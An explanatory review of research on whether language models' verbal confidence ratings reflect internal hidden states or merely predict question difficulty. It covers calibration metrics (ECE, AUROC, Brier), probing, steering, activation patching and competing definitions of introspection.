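# Whether language models' confidence ratings track internal states or only predict correct answers

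## Confidence ratings, hidden states and the tools for comparing them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When someone asks it which country hosted the first football World Cup, it will write "Uruguay", and if they then ask how sure it is, it may add "80% confident". If the model answers several thousand such trivia questions, and about 80% of the answers it labels "80% confident" are right, people can rely on that label when deciding whether to look an answer up, at least for similar questions.

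Where the number comes from is a separate question. The model may build up an internal quantity that reflects how well founded its answer is as it produces that answer, and the 80% may express that quantity. Or the model may have learned from its training text which questions tend to be hard. Anyone can see that a question about World Cup hosts is probably easier than one about a deputy finance minister in 1931, and could attach sensible percentages to both without examining the model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study of calibration in language models, raised this second possibility in a footnote, noting that a model that learns to predict its own success could be learning "how hard is this question in general?"

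Researchers use "confidence rating" or "verbal confidence" for the number or phrase a model outputs to express how confident it is in an answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) notes that most commercial models do not reveal their word probabilities. A rating is therefore often the easiest measure of uncertainty for an outsider to obtain.

### From tokens to a rating

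A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The vector at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states. Anyone who claims that a model's "internal state" carries its confidence has to specify which of these hidden states they mean.

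Each layer of a language model updates the hidden state by adding to it. The layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on each position separately. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), attention is how "bank" comes to mean a riverbank when "water" and "mud" are nearby. If h is the hidden state that enters a layer, the state that leaves it is h plus the contributions of the attention part and the MLP. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel that the model's components read from and write to. Because the residual stream is a sum, what an early layer adds can still be there many layers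 later, whether or not any later layer uses it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving probabilities that add up to 1. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full algebra. The model draws its next token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. It produces a confidence rating the same way as any other word, since the architecture has no separate channel for self-reports. The model writes "80" because the final hidden state at the preceding position gave those digits a high score.

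With causal attention, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so no hidden state can depend on text that comes after it. Suppose a prompt contains a question, an answer, a line break and then a request for a rating. The hidden states at the line break are identical whether or not the request follows. If an experimenter finds a state there that governs the rating, the model must have computed it before the request appeared. Kumaran and colleagues rely on this inference, which fails if instructions at the top of the prompt already mention that a rating is coming.

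### Three quantities called confidence

The word "confidence" covers several quantities in this literature, and they can disagree about the same answer.

Log-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) takes the probabilities of the letters A to D where the answer goes, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses the largest. If the model gives A 0.40, B 0.05, C 0.03 and D 0.02, and the remaining 0.50 to tokens that are not options, its confidence in A is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

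Confidence is harder to measure from token probabilities when answers are free-form. If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the probability of the whole sequence is their product, 0.54. Longer answers tend to score lower because more factors are multiplied, so some researchers use the geometric mean (here 0.73) and others the plain average (0.75). None of these is the probability that the answer is right. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct, and the two wordings compete for probability. A model could therefore give each wording a low probability even when nearly all its probability is on answers that state the same fact.

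A second approach is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. Terranova and colleagues draw ten samples; if seven give the same answer, confidence is 0.7. This avoids the problem of wording, provided someone groups equivalent answers. But it requires ten runs, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.0.

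The model writes the confidence rating itself, such as "73%" or "almost certain", on request. Getting one takes a single run and no access to the model's internals. It is the only one of the three that the model states; the researcher computes the other two. A bad rating is therefore ambiguous. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that ratings mix two questions, and a model could fail at either: whether it has internal information about its uncertainty, and whether its words convey that information accurately.

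A researcher can calculate a confidence rating from the probabilities of all the digits the model might have written, instead of using only the rating it wrote. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for the first decimal place, treating a 7 as 0.75 and an 8 as 0.85, so a model split evenly between the two gets 0.80. The result is still a confidence rating, though a finer-grained one, because the calculation uses the probabilities of the rating's tokens rather than the answer's.

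The timing of a confidence rating also affects what it can measure. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance of success given only the question from the chance that a particular answer is right, given the question, the reasoning and the answer. A rating made before the answer can at best estimate the first. It may draw on what the model has learned about the subject, but it cannot reflect an evaluation of an answer the model has not yet produced.

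### Two ways to score a rating

The usual scores need two things for each question: a confidence number and a verdict of right or wrong. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. For example, suppose a model rates five answers at 90% confidence and gets four right, then rates another five at 60% and gets two right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 percentage points in the first bin and 20 in the second, so the ECE is 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

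AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) defines it as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Ties usually count as half. The ten answers above include six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 12 pairs and the lower in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Subtracting 15 points from every rating lowers the ECE to 0.05 but leaves the AUROC unchanged because the order is the same.

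A model can have a perfect ECE and an AUROC no better than chance, or a perfect AUROC and a poor ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model that always writes 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which answers to doubt. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, a combination that *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a degenerate case. A model that got half its answers right, and rated every right one at 99% and every wrong one at 91%, would have an AUROC of 1. With ten bins of equal width, all its ratings would fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 95% and accuracy is 50%, so its ECE would be 0.45.

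Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the bins. Suppose half the answers are rated 61% and 80% of them are right, while the other half are rated 69% and 50% of them are right. In a single bin from 60% to 70%, average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the ECE is 0. With the two groups in separate bins, it is 0.19. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins, while Terranova and colleagues use bins of equal width. Many papers therefore add the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which needs no bins and reflects both calibration and separation. The ten answers above have a Brier score of 0.225, slightly better than the 0.24 that a constant rating of 60% would have scored.

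Good scores on both ECE and AUROC don't establish where a confidence rating comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easy-looking questions correctly and 40 of 100 hard-looking ones. A rule based only on the wording of the question could assign 90% confidence to the first kind and 40% to the second. Its ECE would be exactly 0 and its AUROC about 0.77, well above chance. Someone who knew the two accuracy rates could produce these ratings by hand without seeing any hidden states.

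### Reading and altering hidden states

To get further, researchers have to look at the hidden states themselves, and they have three main tools for it.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts some property from a hidden state. To build one for confidence, a researcher runs the model on many questions, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position (the first token after the answer, for instance), and labels each state with whether the answer was right or with the rating the model gave. The probe learns a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in the state, so that their weighted sum matches the label as closely as possible, and the researcher then tests it on new questions. If the probe predicts well, the information is present in a form simple enough to extract, but this doesn't show that the model uses it, a limitation that Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing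 Classifiers*. The information may be left over from an earlier step of processing. Hidden states also carry information about the question, so a probe that predicts correctness may be relying on the question's difficulty.

Steering changes a model's hidden state without changing its weights. Researchers commonly average the hidden states from cases of one kind, such as answers with high ratings, and subtract the average from cases of the opposite kind to get a direction, v. While the model processes a new question, they replace the hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push, and let the remaining layers run as usual. In a well-known demonstration of the general idea, recounted by Beckmann and Queloz, researchers forced a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge. If pushing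 along a "high confidence" direction raises the ratings, the change to the hidden state caused the rise, which no probe can establish. It is harder to tell exactly what the push altered. Barez and colleagues warn that one vector can disturb several features at once. A direction that makes a model write more assertively in general would also raise its ratings.

Activation patching intervenes with a hidden state taken from a real run rather than a constructed change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, one that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and one that places the Colosseum in Rome. The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its hidden states, runs the second to confirm that it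 gives "Rome", then runs the second again with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the first. If the output changes to "Paris", that state carried enough information to change the answer. If the output stays the same, the information may be elsewhere, or the model may hold copies of it at several positions.

A researcher can copy the hidden state just after an answer that the model rated highly and use it to replace the state at the same position after an answer that it rated poorly. If the second rating rises, this shows that the copied state influences what the model writes. But the copied state also contains other information, including traces of the first question and its answer. The experiment therefore also needs swaps between answers with equal ratings, to measure how much this other information changes the rating by itself.

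## Calibration: how well confidence matches correct answers

Most researchers who study confidence ratings compare a model's confidence with its accuracy over hundreds or thousands of questions, without looking at its hidden states.

### Choosing, checking and predicting

Much of this work follows the approach of a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Most of the tests used pretrained models, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained as assistants. The simplest test measured log-probability confidence on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. On BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks, the probabilities the largest model gave to the options came close to how often those options were correct. Calibration improved with model size in almost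 every case, and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples.

Calibration depended a good deal on the question format. It was worse when the model had to write out an option in full instead of giving its letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Ranking four concrete options is apparently easier for a model than judging whether any of them is right.

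Open-ended questions have no answer options, so Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, pasted the question and answer into a new prompt, and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False. They call the probability the model gives to "(A)" P(True), and it applies to the whole answer, whatever its wording. Without examples from the same task, P(True) was badly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and on short-answer tasks it improved further when the prompt also listed five answers the model had sampled for the same question. Some of that further improvement may come from counting how many of the five answers agree, which anyone reading the prompt could do.

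P(True) also works on answers from other models. Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers written by models of the other sizes. They found that larger models judged better and that smaller models' answers were always easier to judge. A good P(True) therefore shows that a model is skilled at checking answers, which it can do without knowing how it produced them.

A model produces P(IK), short for "probability that I know", before it gives any answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the training target. They added a "value head", a small extra output that turns the hidden state at the question's last token into a probability. They had also tried asking the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped the idea after seeing no major gains in early experiments. Because the model never writes P(IK), it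 is not a confidence rating. It resembles a probe, except that the researchers trained the whole model along with the value head. That training could have reshaped the hidden states to suit the task, so accurate P(IK) estimates do not show that the hidden states already held the information in an easily readable form.

P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. The table shows the 52-billion-parameter model's results on other tasks, after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python. Neither version was trained on the maths word problems.

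| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

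On new kinds of questions, the ranking of the model's confidence ratings held up better than their values. After training only on trivia, the model ranked arithmetic questions in nearly the right order, but its Brier score (lower is better) was more than four times as high as it was after arithmetic was added to the training set. On the missing-word task, the trivia-trained version gave every question a low confidence rating, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 that a rating of 50% on every question would give.

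P(IK) also changed with the rest of the prompt, although the researchers had trained it on questions without supporting material. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%, but this rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On maths word problems, longer hints generally raised P(IK), misleading hints raised it less than good ones, and hints for a different problem lowered it. P(IK) evidently reflects more than a memorised list of hard topics. However, a person who read the same article would also have thought the model more likely to answer correctly.

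To check whether P(IK) only measures general difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Model A correctly answered 650 trivia questions that model B got wrong, and B correctly answered 826 that A got wrong. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. So P(IK) is partly specific to each model, but the difference is about 6 percentage points.

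In a further test, they trained both models to predict A's successes, and then both to predict B's. B predicted its own successes better than A did (an AUROC of 0.872, against 0.846), but the two models predicted A's successes equally well (0.863). If P(IK) depended mainly on self-knowledge, A should also have predicted its own successes better than B did.

### Training a model to state its confidence

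Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to show a model expressing calibrated confidence in its own words, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic question with a statement such as "Confidence: 61%". The training label for each question was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If it got 44% of a certain kind of subtraction right, the label was 44% for every question of that kind, whether or not the particular answer was correct. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce odd labels, such as low confidence for 10 × 10 = 100 because GPT-3 finds most two-digit multiplications hard.

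In another version, the model gave its confidence as one of five words instead of a percentage. Arbitrary names ("john", "sam" and so on) worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest", so the model did not depend on the everyday meaning of confidence words.

All the training questions involved addition, subtraction or similar operations, and GPT-3's median accuracy on them was 21%. Its median accuracy was 65% on a test set of questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime below some number. To stay calibrated, GPT-3 had to give higher confidence ratings on this set, and it did, though not by enough. Its ratings had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the best constant rating from the training set (0.341) and log-probability confidence (0.374). On multiplication and division, the ratings (0.155) did no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than log-probability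 confidence (0.104).

Lin and colleagues also checked whether a crude difficulty rule could explain the result. They trained a simple statistical model on the same labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3's word-based ratings had a clearly better Brier score than this model on multiplication and division (0.127 against 0.177, where lower is better), but were barely better on questions with many right answers (0.290 against 0.297). These results count against the three features as a full explanation, but the ratings could still reflect a better reading of the question's text, which GPT-3 was certainly capable of.

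The researchers took the results as tentative evidence that GPT-3 had learned to express uncertainty it already had. They noted that a model could be calibrated by "simply imitating a calibrated individual", but thought this unlikely because GPT-3's strengths in arithmetic differ so much from a person's. However, GPT-3 could have learned calibration without imitating anyone, because the training labels contained its success rate on each type of question.

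### Asking without training

Once chat assistants became common, researchers began asking them to rate their confidence as a number. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Developers had trained all five with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer and can distort a model's probabilities. The assistants' ratings were often better calibrated than confidence measured by agreement among ten sampled answers. On trivia, GPT-4's ratings had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for agreement. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its ratings had an ECE of 0.350. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each improved calibration. With four guesses instead of one, GPT-3.5's ECE on science questions fell from 0.234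 to 0.065.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less favorable results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* The models' ratings fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether the answers were right or wrong. Average AUROC over eight datasets was 0.51 for GPT-3 and 0.63 for GPT-4. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models may be copying how people talk about confidence, since similar numbers are common in training text.

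One of their results is a real case of a constant rating with a good ECE. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school maths problems, it got 93.6% right and rated every answer 100%. Its ECE was therefore 0.064, the same as its error rate.

### Current models

Companies have since replaced the models that received those scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. One human volunteer also answered the questions, with internet access and a minute for each. The last column below, calculated from the accuracies, gives the Brier score that each model and the volunteer would have received by always giving their average accuracy as their confidence.

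| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

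The best models' ratings are now about as good as the volunteer's and much better than a constant rating. The ratings from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model of the same generation, were worse than a constant 55% would have been.

The benchmark mixes four kinds of question, though, and some are easy to recognise. A quarter of the questions concern facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a given day. Models tended to give 25% confidence on these, the chance of guessing right among four options, even when they were right much more often. Ratings based on the look of the question would produce this pattern, but so would ratings based on an internal state that marks the answer as a guess.

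Results elsewhere are similarly mixed. On proof problems, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026)

 reports average calibration errors of 0.12 or 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while other models' ratings were usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points. For the newer GPT-6 family, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gives an ECE of 0.113 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.074 for GPT-6 Sol on a small set of patient cases. Those two figures use the probability attached to the chosen answer, and not a separate confidence rating.

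*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is the widest comparison of how well confidence ratings separate right from wrong answers, covering 33 models and 1,500 exam questions. AUROC, which measures this separation, ranged from 0.498 (chance) for the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 0.649. The ratings separated right from wrong answers best in applied and professional subjects and worst in formal reasoning and natural science, and average accuracy did not explain the difference.

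Cacioli also asked why newer models score better, using questions that an older model had answered wrongly with confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions Gemma 3 27B had confidently missed, and was about as confident as the older model on the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but average confidence on the remaining errors fell from 89.1 to 81.2. Cacioli reads this drop as better monitoring, but confidence fell almost as much, from 85.7 to 77.9, on the questions Opus 4.5 now got right. A model that had become more cautious about hard-looking questions in general would show the same drop on both sets of questions.

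Models' ratings still cluster near the top of the scale. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), four of five models had average ratings of 95% to 99%. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 88.9%, and its AUROC was 0.812 with these ratings but 0.507 with P(True). Its results also varied between tests, so a single score is weak evidence about a model's ratings in general. In Oliveira's *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), it gave a rating of 100 on eleven of twelve factual questions and 95 on the other, but answered only eight correctly. On a different set of 24 questions, using a scale from 1 to 10, its ratings followed its accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

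Small open models are worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum ratings more than 90% of the time when the prompt just asks for a percentage. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that this is a different problem from poor calibration, because rescaling can't recover the order of the answers once nearly every rating is the same.

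A model's confidence may become miscalibrated only when the model writes it as a number. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to pick a number from a five-point scale. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states can also contain well-calibrated information about accuracy that the ratings leave out.

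### Calibrated without access, miscalibrated with it

The rater that sees only the text of each question rates 100 easy-looking questions at 90% and 100 hard-looking ones at 40%. These ratings match the model's accuracy on each kind, so the rater's ECE is 0.

The AUROC compares each of the 130 right answers with each of the 70 wrong ones, which makes 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 90 × 60 = 5,400 pairs and the lower in 40 × 10 = 400. The remaining 3,300 are ties and count half. That gives 7,050/9,100, or 0.77, about the level of the better models in Cacioli's comparison. The AUROC is above 0.5 only because the ratings separate easy questions from hard ones. Within either group, it is exactly 0.5.

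A model that learned Lin and colleagues' labels perfectly would behave much like this rater. The rater is also realistic for other models, because difficulty is partly shared across models. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* that several signs of uncertainty in one model correlate with the error rates of others.

Suppose a model has an internal signal s with four equally common levels, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and its answers are correct at exactly those rates. It reports its confidence as 0.8 + 0.2s, which gives ratings of 84%, 88%, 92% and 96%. The rating depends only on the signal, and anyone who knew the formula could recover the signal from it. But average confidence is 90% and accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 0.40. The AUROC is 0.75, the same as for the signal itself. The rater with no access to the model does better on both measures.

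Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions after RLHF. Dividing the options' scores by 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed this on three evaluations. With two options, that correction turns 95% into 76% and 99% into 86%. The training had mostly distorted the scale of the probabilities and left the information in them intact. Tian and colleagues applied a similar one-number correction to GPT-4's confidence ratings instead of log-probabilities, and the expected calibration error (ECE) on TruthfulQA fell from 0.350 to 0.156.

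If a rating was well calibrated on a hospital's past questions, staff can rely on it to decide which answers to check, whatever produces the rating, as long as the questions and the model stay much the same. Suppose the hospital switches to a cheaper model that gets 60% of the easy-looking questions right and 10% of the hard-looking ones. The text-only rater still gives ratings of 90% and 40%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30. A rating that depended on the new model's internal signal could have fallen along with the model's accuracy, but the hospital could not have used calibration scores from the old questions to tell which kind of rating it had.

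## What it would mean for a rating to track an internal state

The hospital that switched to a cheaper model could not tell whether the model's ratings came from surface features of each question or from something inside the model. To find out, the hospital would first have to decide what "tracking an internal state" means. People use the phrase for at least three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

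The information claim is that a model's ratings reveal something about its internal state that an observer could not learn from the text. Suppose two trivia questions look equally hard, but the model knows the answer to one and guesses at the other. If it gives 90% confidence for the first and 50% for the second, its ratings distinguish two cases that someone who saw only the text would rate the same.

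The dependence claim is that changing the hidden variable while keeping the text the same would change the rating. This claim is causal, so testing it requires an intervention such as steering or activation patching.

The content claim is that the internal variable a rating depends on is the one it is supposed to report. Prompts often specify that variable. In the prompt used in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model has to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", "based on how likely the answer above is to be correct". If its rating followed its familiarity with the topic instead, the rating would still depend on an internal variable, but the content claim would be false.

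The claims get harder to establish in that order, but a later one can be true of a rating even if the earlier ones are not. For example, a model could base its rating on an internal estimate of how hard the question looks. Changing that estimate would change the rating, so the dependence claim would be true, but anyone who read the question could have made the same estimate.

### The text fixes the hidden state

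Taken literally, the information claim is always false. A language model with fixed weights always produces the same hidden states and next-token probabilities from the same text. The only random step is drawing a token, which then becomes part of the text. The whole text x therefore determines the hidden state h, so once x is known, h adds no information about the rating r, or I(r; h | x) = 0. An observer with the weights and enough computing time could work out every hidden state from the text.

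Researchers can still test the claim by limiting what the observer can compute. They might give the question and answer to a small classifier or a different language model, then check whether the original model's ratings predict its correct answers better than this observer does. "Beyond the text" then means "beyond what this observer can extract from the text", so a model may look self-aware only because the observer is weak.

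*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments in which models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own hidden states. A linear classifier that saw only the initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels about as well as the models or better. So even a simple observer could predict the labels from the text, without access to the hidden states.

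Another approach is to hold the difficulty of a task constant and vary details that should not matter. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method from research on animals. An animal's senses are noisy, so the same picture produces different internal evidence each time. A model has no such noise, so the study used many pictures of equal difficulty. Each showed two patches of visual noise, and Qwen 2.5 7B had to choose the one with the higher contrast. The random pattern varied between pictures, but the difference in contrast stayed the same.

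The researchers measured the gap between the model's scores for its two possible answers just before the softmax. Among equally difficult pictures, the model was more likely to be right when the gap was larger. Over all the contrast trials, the AUROC for predicting correct answers was 0.864 using the difference in contrast, 0.907 using the gap, and 0.926 using both. The gap therefore carries information that the experimenters' measure of difficulty lacks. But the random patterns are also in the pictures, and a better observer might have learned which ones mislead the model. The gap is also a form of log-probability confidence, so the result does not show that a confidence rating carries the same information.

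An intervention avoids the problem altogether, because the text no longer determines a hidden state that a researcher has overwritten.

### Every output depends on some hidden state

Some version of the dependence claim is always true, because any number a model writes comes from a hidden state, even if the model has only memorised a list of hard topics. Singh and colleagues point out that when a model labels a film review or similar text as positive, the label also depends on its hidden states, but nobody concludes that the model is introspecting on its representation of sentiment.

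A rating's dependence on an internal state is informative when the state exists before the model is asked about its confidence, because a state just before the rating may encode only the choice of digits. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) recorded hidden states at the line break after the answer. The instruction to check the answer came later, so these states could not depend on it.

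The evidence is also stronger if the state's effect transfers between questions. If a direction calculated from geography questions also moves ratings on chemistry questions, it is unlikely to represent particular countries or rivers. Singh and colleagues add that researchers should separate what a state supposedly represents from the cues that usually accompany it. For example, a state that represents the chance of being right should stay low for wrong answers that the model produces fluently and high for right answers that it produces haltingly.

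The most useful evidence that a rating tracks an internal state may be that the same state also affects other behaviour. If the state that sets the rating also determines whether the model withholds its answer, the rating and the decision have a common cause. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, apply this idea to preferences. They trained models to choose between products, such as washing machines, for fictional characters with randomly generated tastes, and then asked the models how much each feature mattered. They compared 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose about equally well, but only one described its choices accurately. For each model, they scored how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate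 ones, on a measure where 1 means the same pattern. The accurate reports apparently relied more on the components that made the choices.

An intervention can change a model's report without acting through the state the report describes, as Morris and Plunkett point out in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. For instance, a "high confidence" direction might directly raise the scores of the digits "95" without changing the model's evaluation of its answer. A researcher who saw the ratings go up could wrongly conclude that they depend on that evaluation. The safest interventions are those that could plausibly change the report only through the state itself.

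### Strength of evidence and chance of being right

A variable can predict correct answers, and even control the rating, while representing the strength of the evidence rather than the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a model compares two pictures and its internal evidence favours the left one by 2 units. With sharp pictures, a lead of 2 units might mean that the model is right 95% of the time, but with blurred ones only 70%. A rating of the chance of being right should therefore fall from 95% to 70% when the pictures are blurred, whereas a rating that followed the raw evidence would stay the same.

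Kumaran and colleagues could not tell which of these the score gap in their contrast experiment resembles, because their pictures varied the strength and the reliability of the evidence together. At any one level of reliability, both candidates would rank the answers in the same order. To distinguish them, researchers would have to vary reliability separately from strength and check whether answers with the same score gap are still equally accurate.

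A variable may also include irrelevant information. The same researchers imagine a memory test in which a model must say which of two items it has seen more often during the experiment. If the model cannot separate this from how familiar the items were beforehand, its confidence may be misleading even if it weighs its evidence well, because some of that evidence is irrelevant to the question. Trivia questions could have a similar problem. A misconception that appears thousands of times in the training text might leave as strong a signal as a fact, and a rating that accurately tracked the signal would be high for both.

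### What counts as introspection

Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed many of these issues under the name of introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives the loosest current definition. By this definition, a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

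When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, its answer included the claim that it had "read the poem aloud several times". It had not, and they attributed this claim to imitation of human writers. They were more impressed by its reports of its sampling temperature, a number that divides the model's scores for possible next words before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely words come up more often. At a low setting, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and reported a low temperature. At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and reported a high one. Comșa and Shanahan counted this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had affected the report through the sentence Gemini wrote, though the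 reports were not always right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. It would count someone as introspecting if they woke up, read a thermometer that a researcher had used on them while they slept, and reported a fever. They propose that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that a model must learn about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less.

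They then repeated the temperature test with two GPT and two Gemini models, asking for a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). All four nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature used to generate their own sentences and those of other models. The models did no better than chance, and were no more accurate on their own sentences than on others.

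These results undermine Comșa and Shanahan's example but have little bearing on confidence. The program applies the temperature after the last layer, so the model can't read it directly, and no hidden state reflects it until a sampled word is fed back in as text. Hidden states could well differ, however, between a well-founded answer and a guess.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses four criteria:

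- Accuracy: the model's description of its state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to is accurate, but its description is not grounded.
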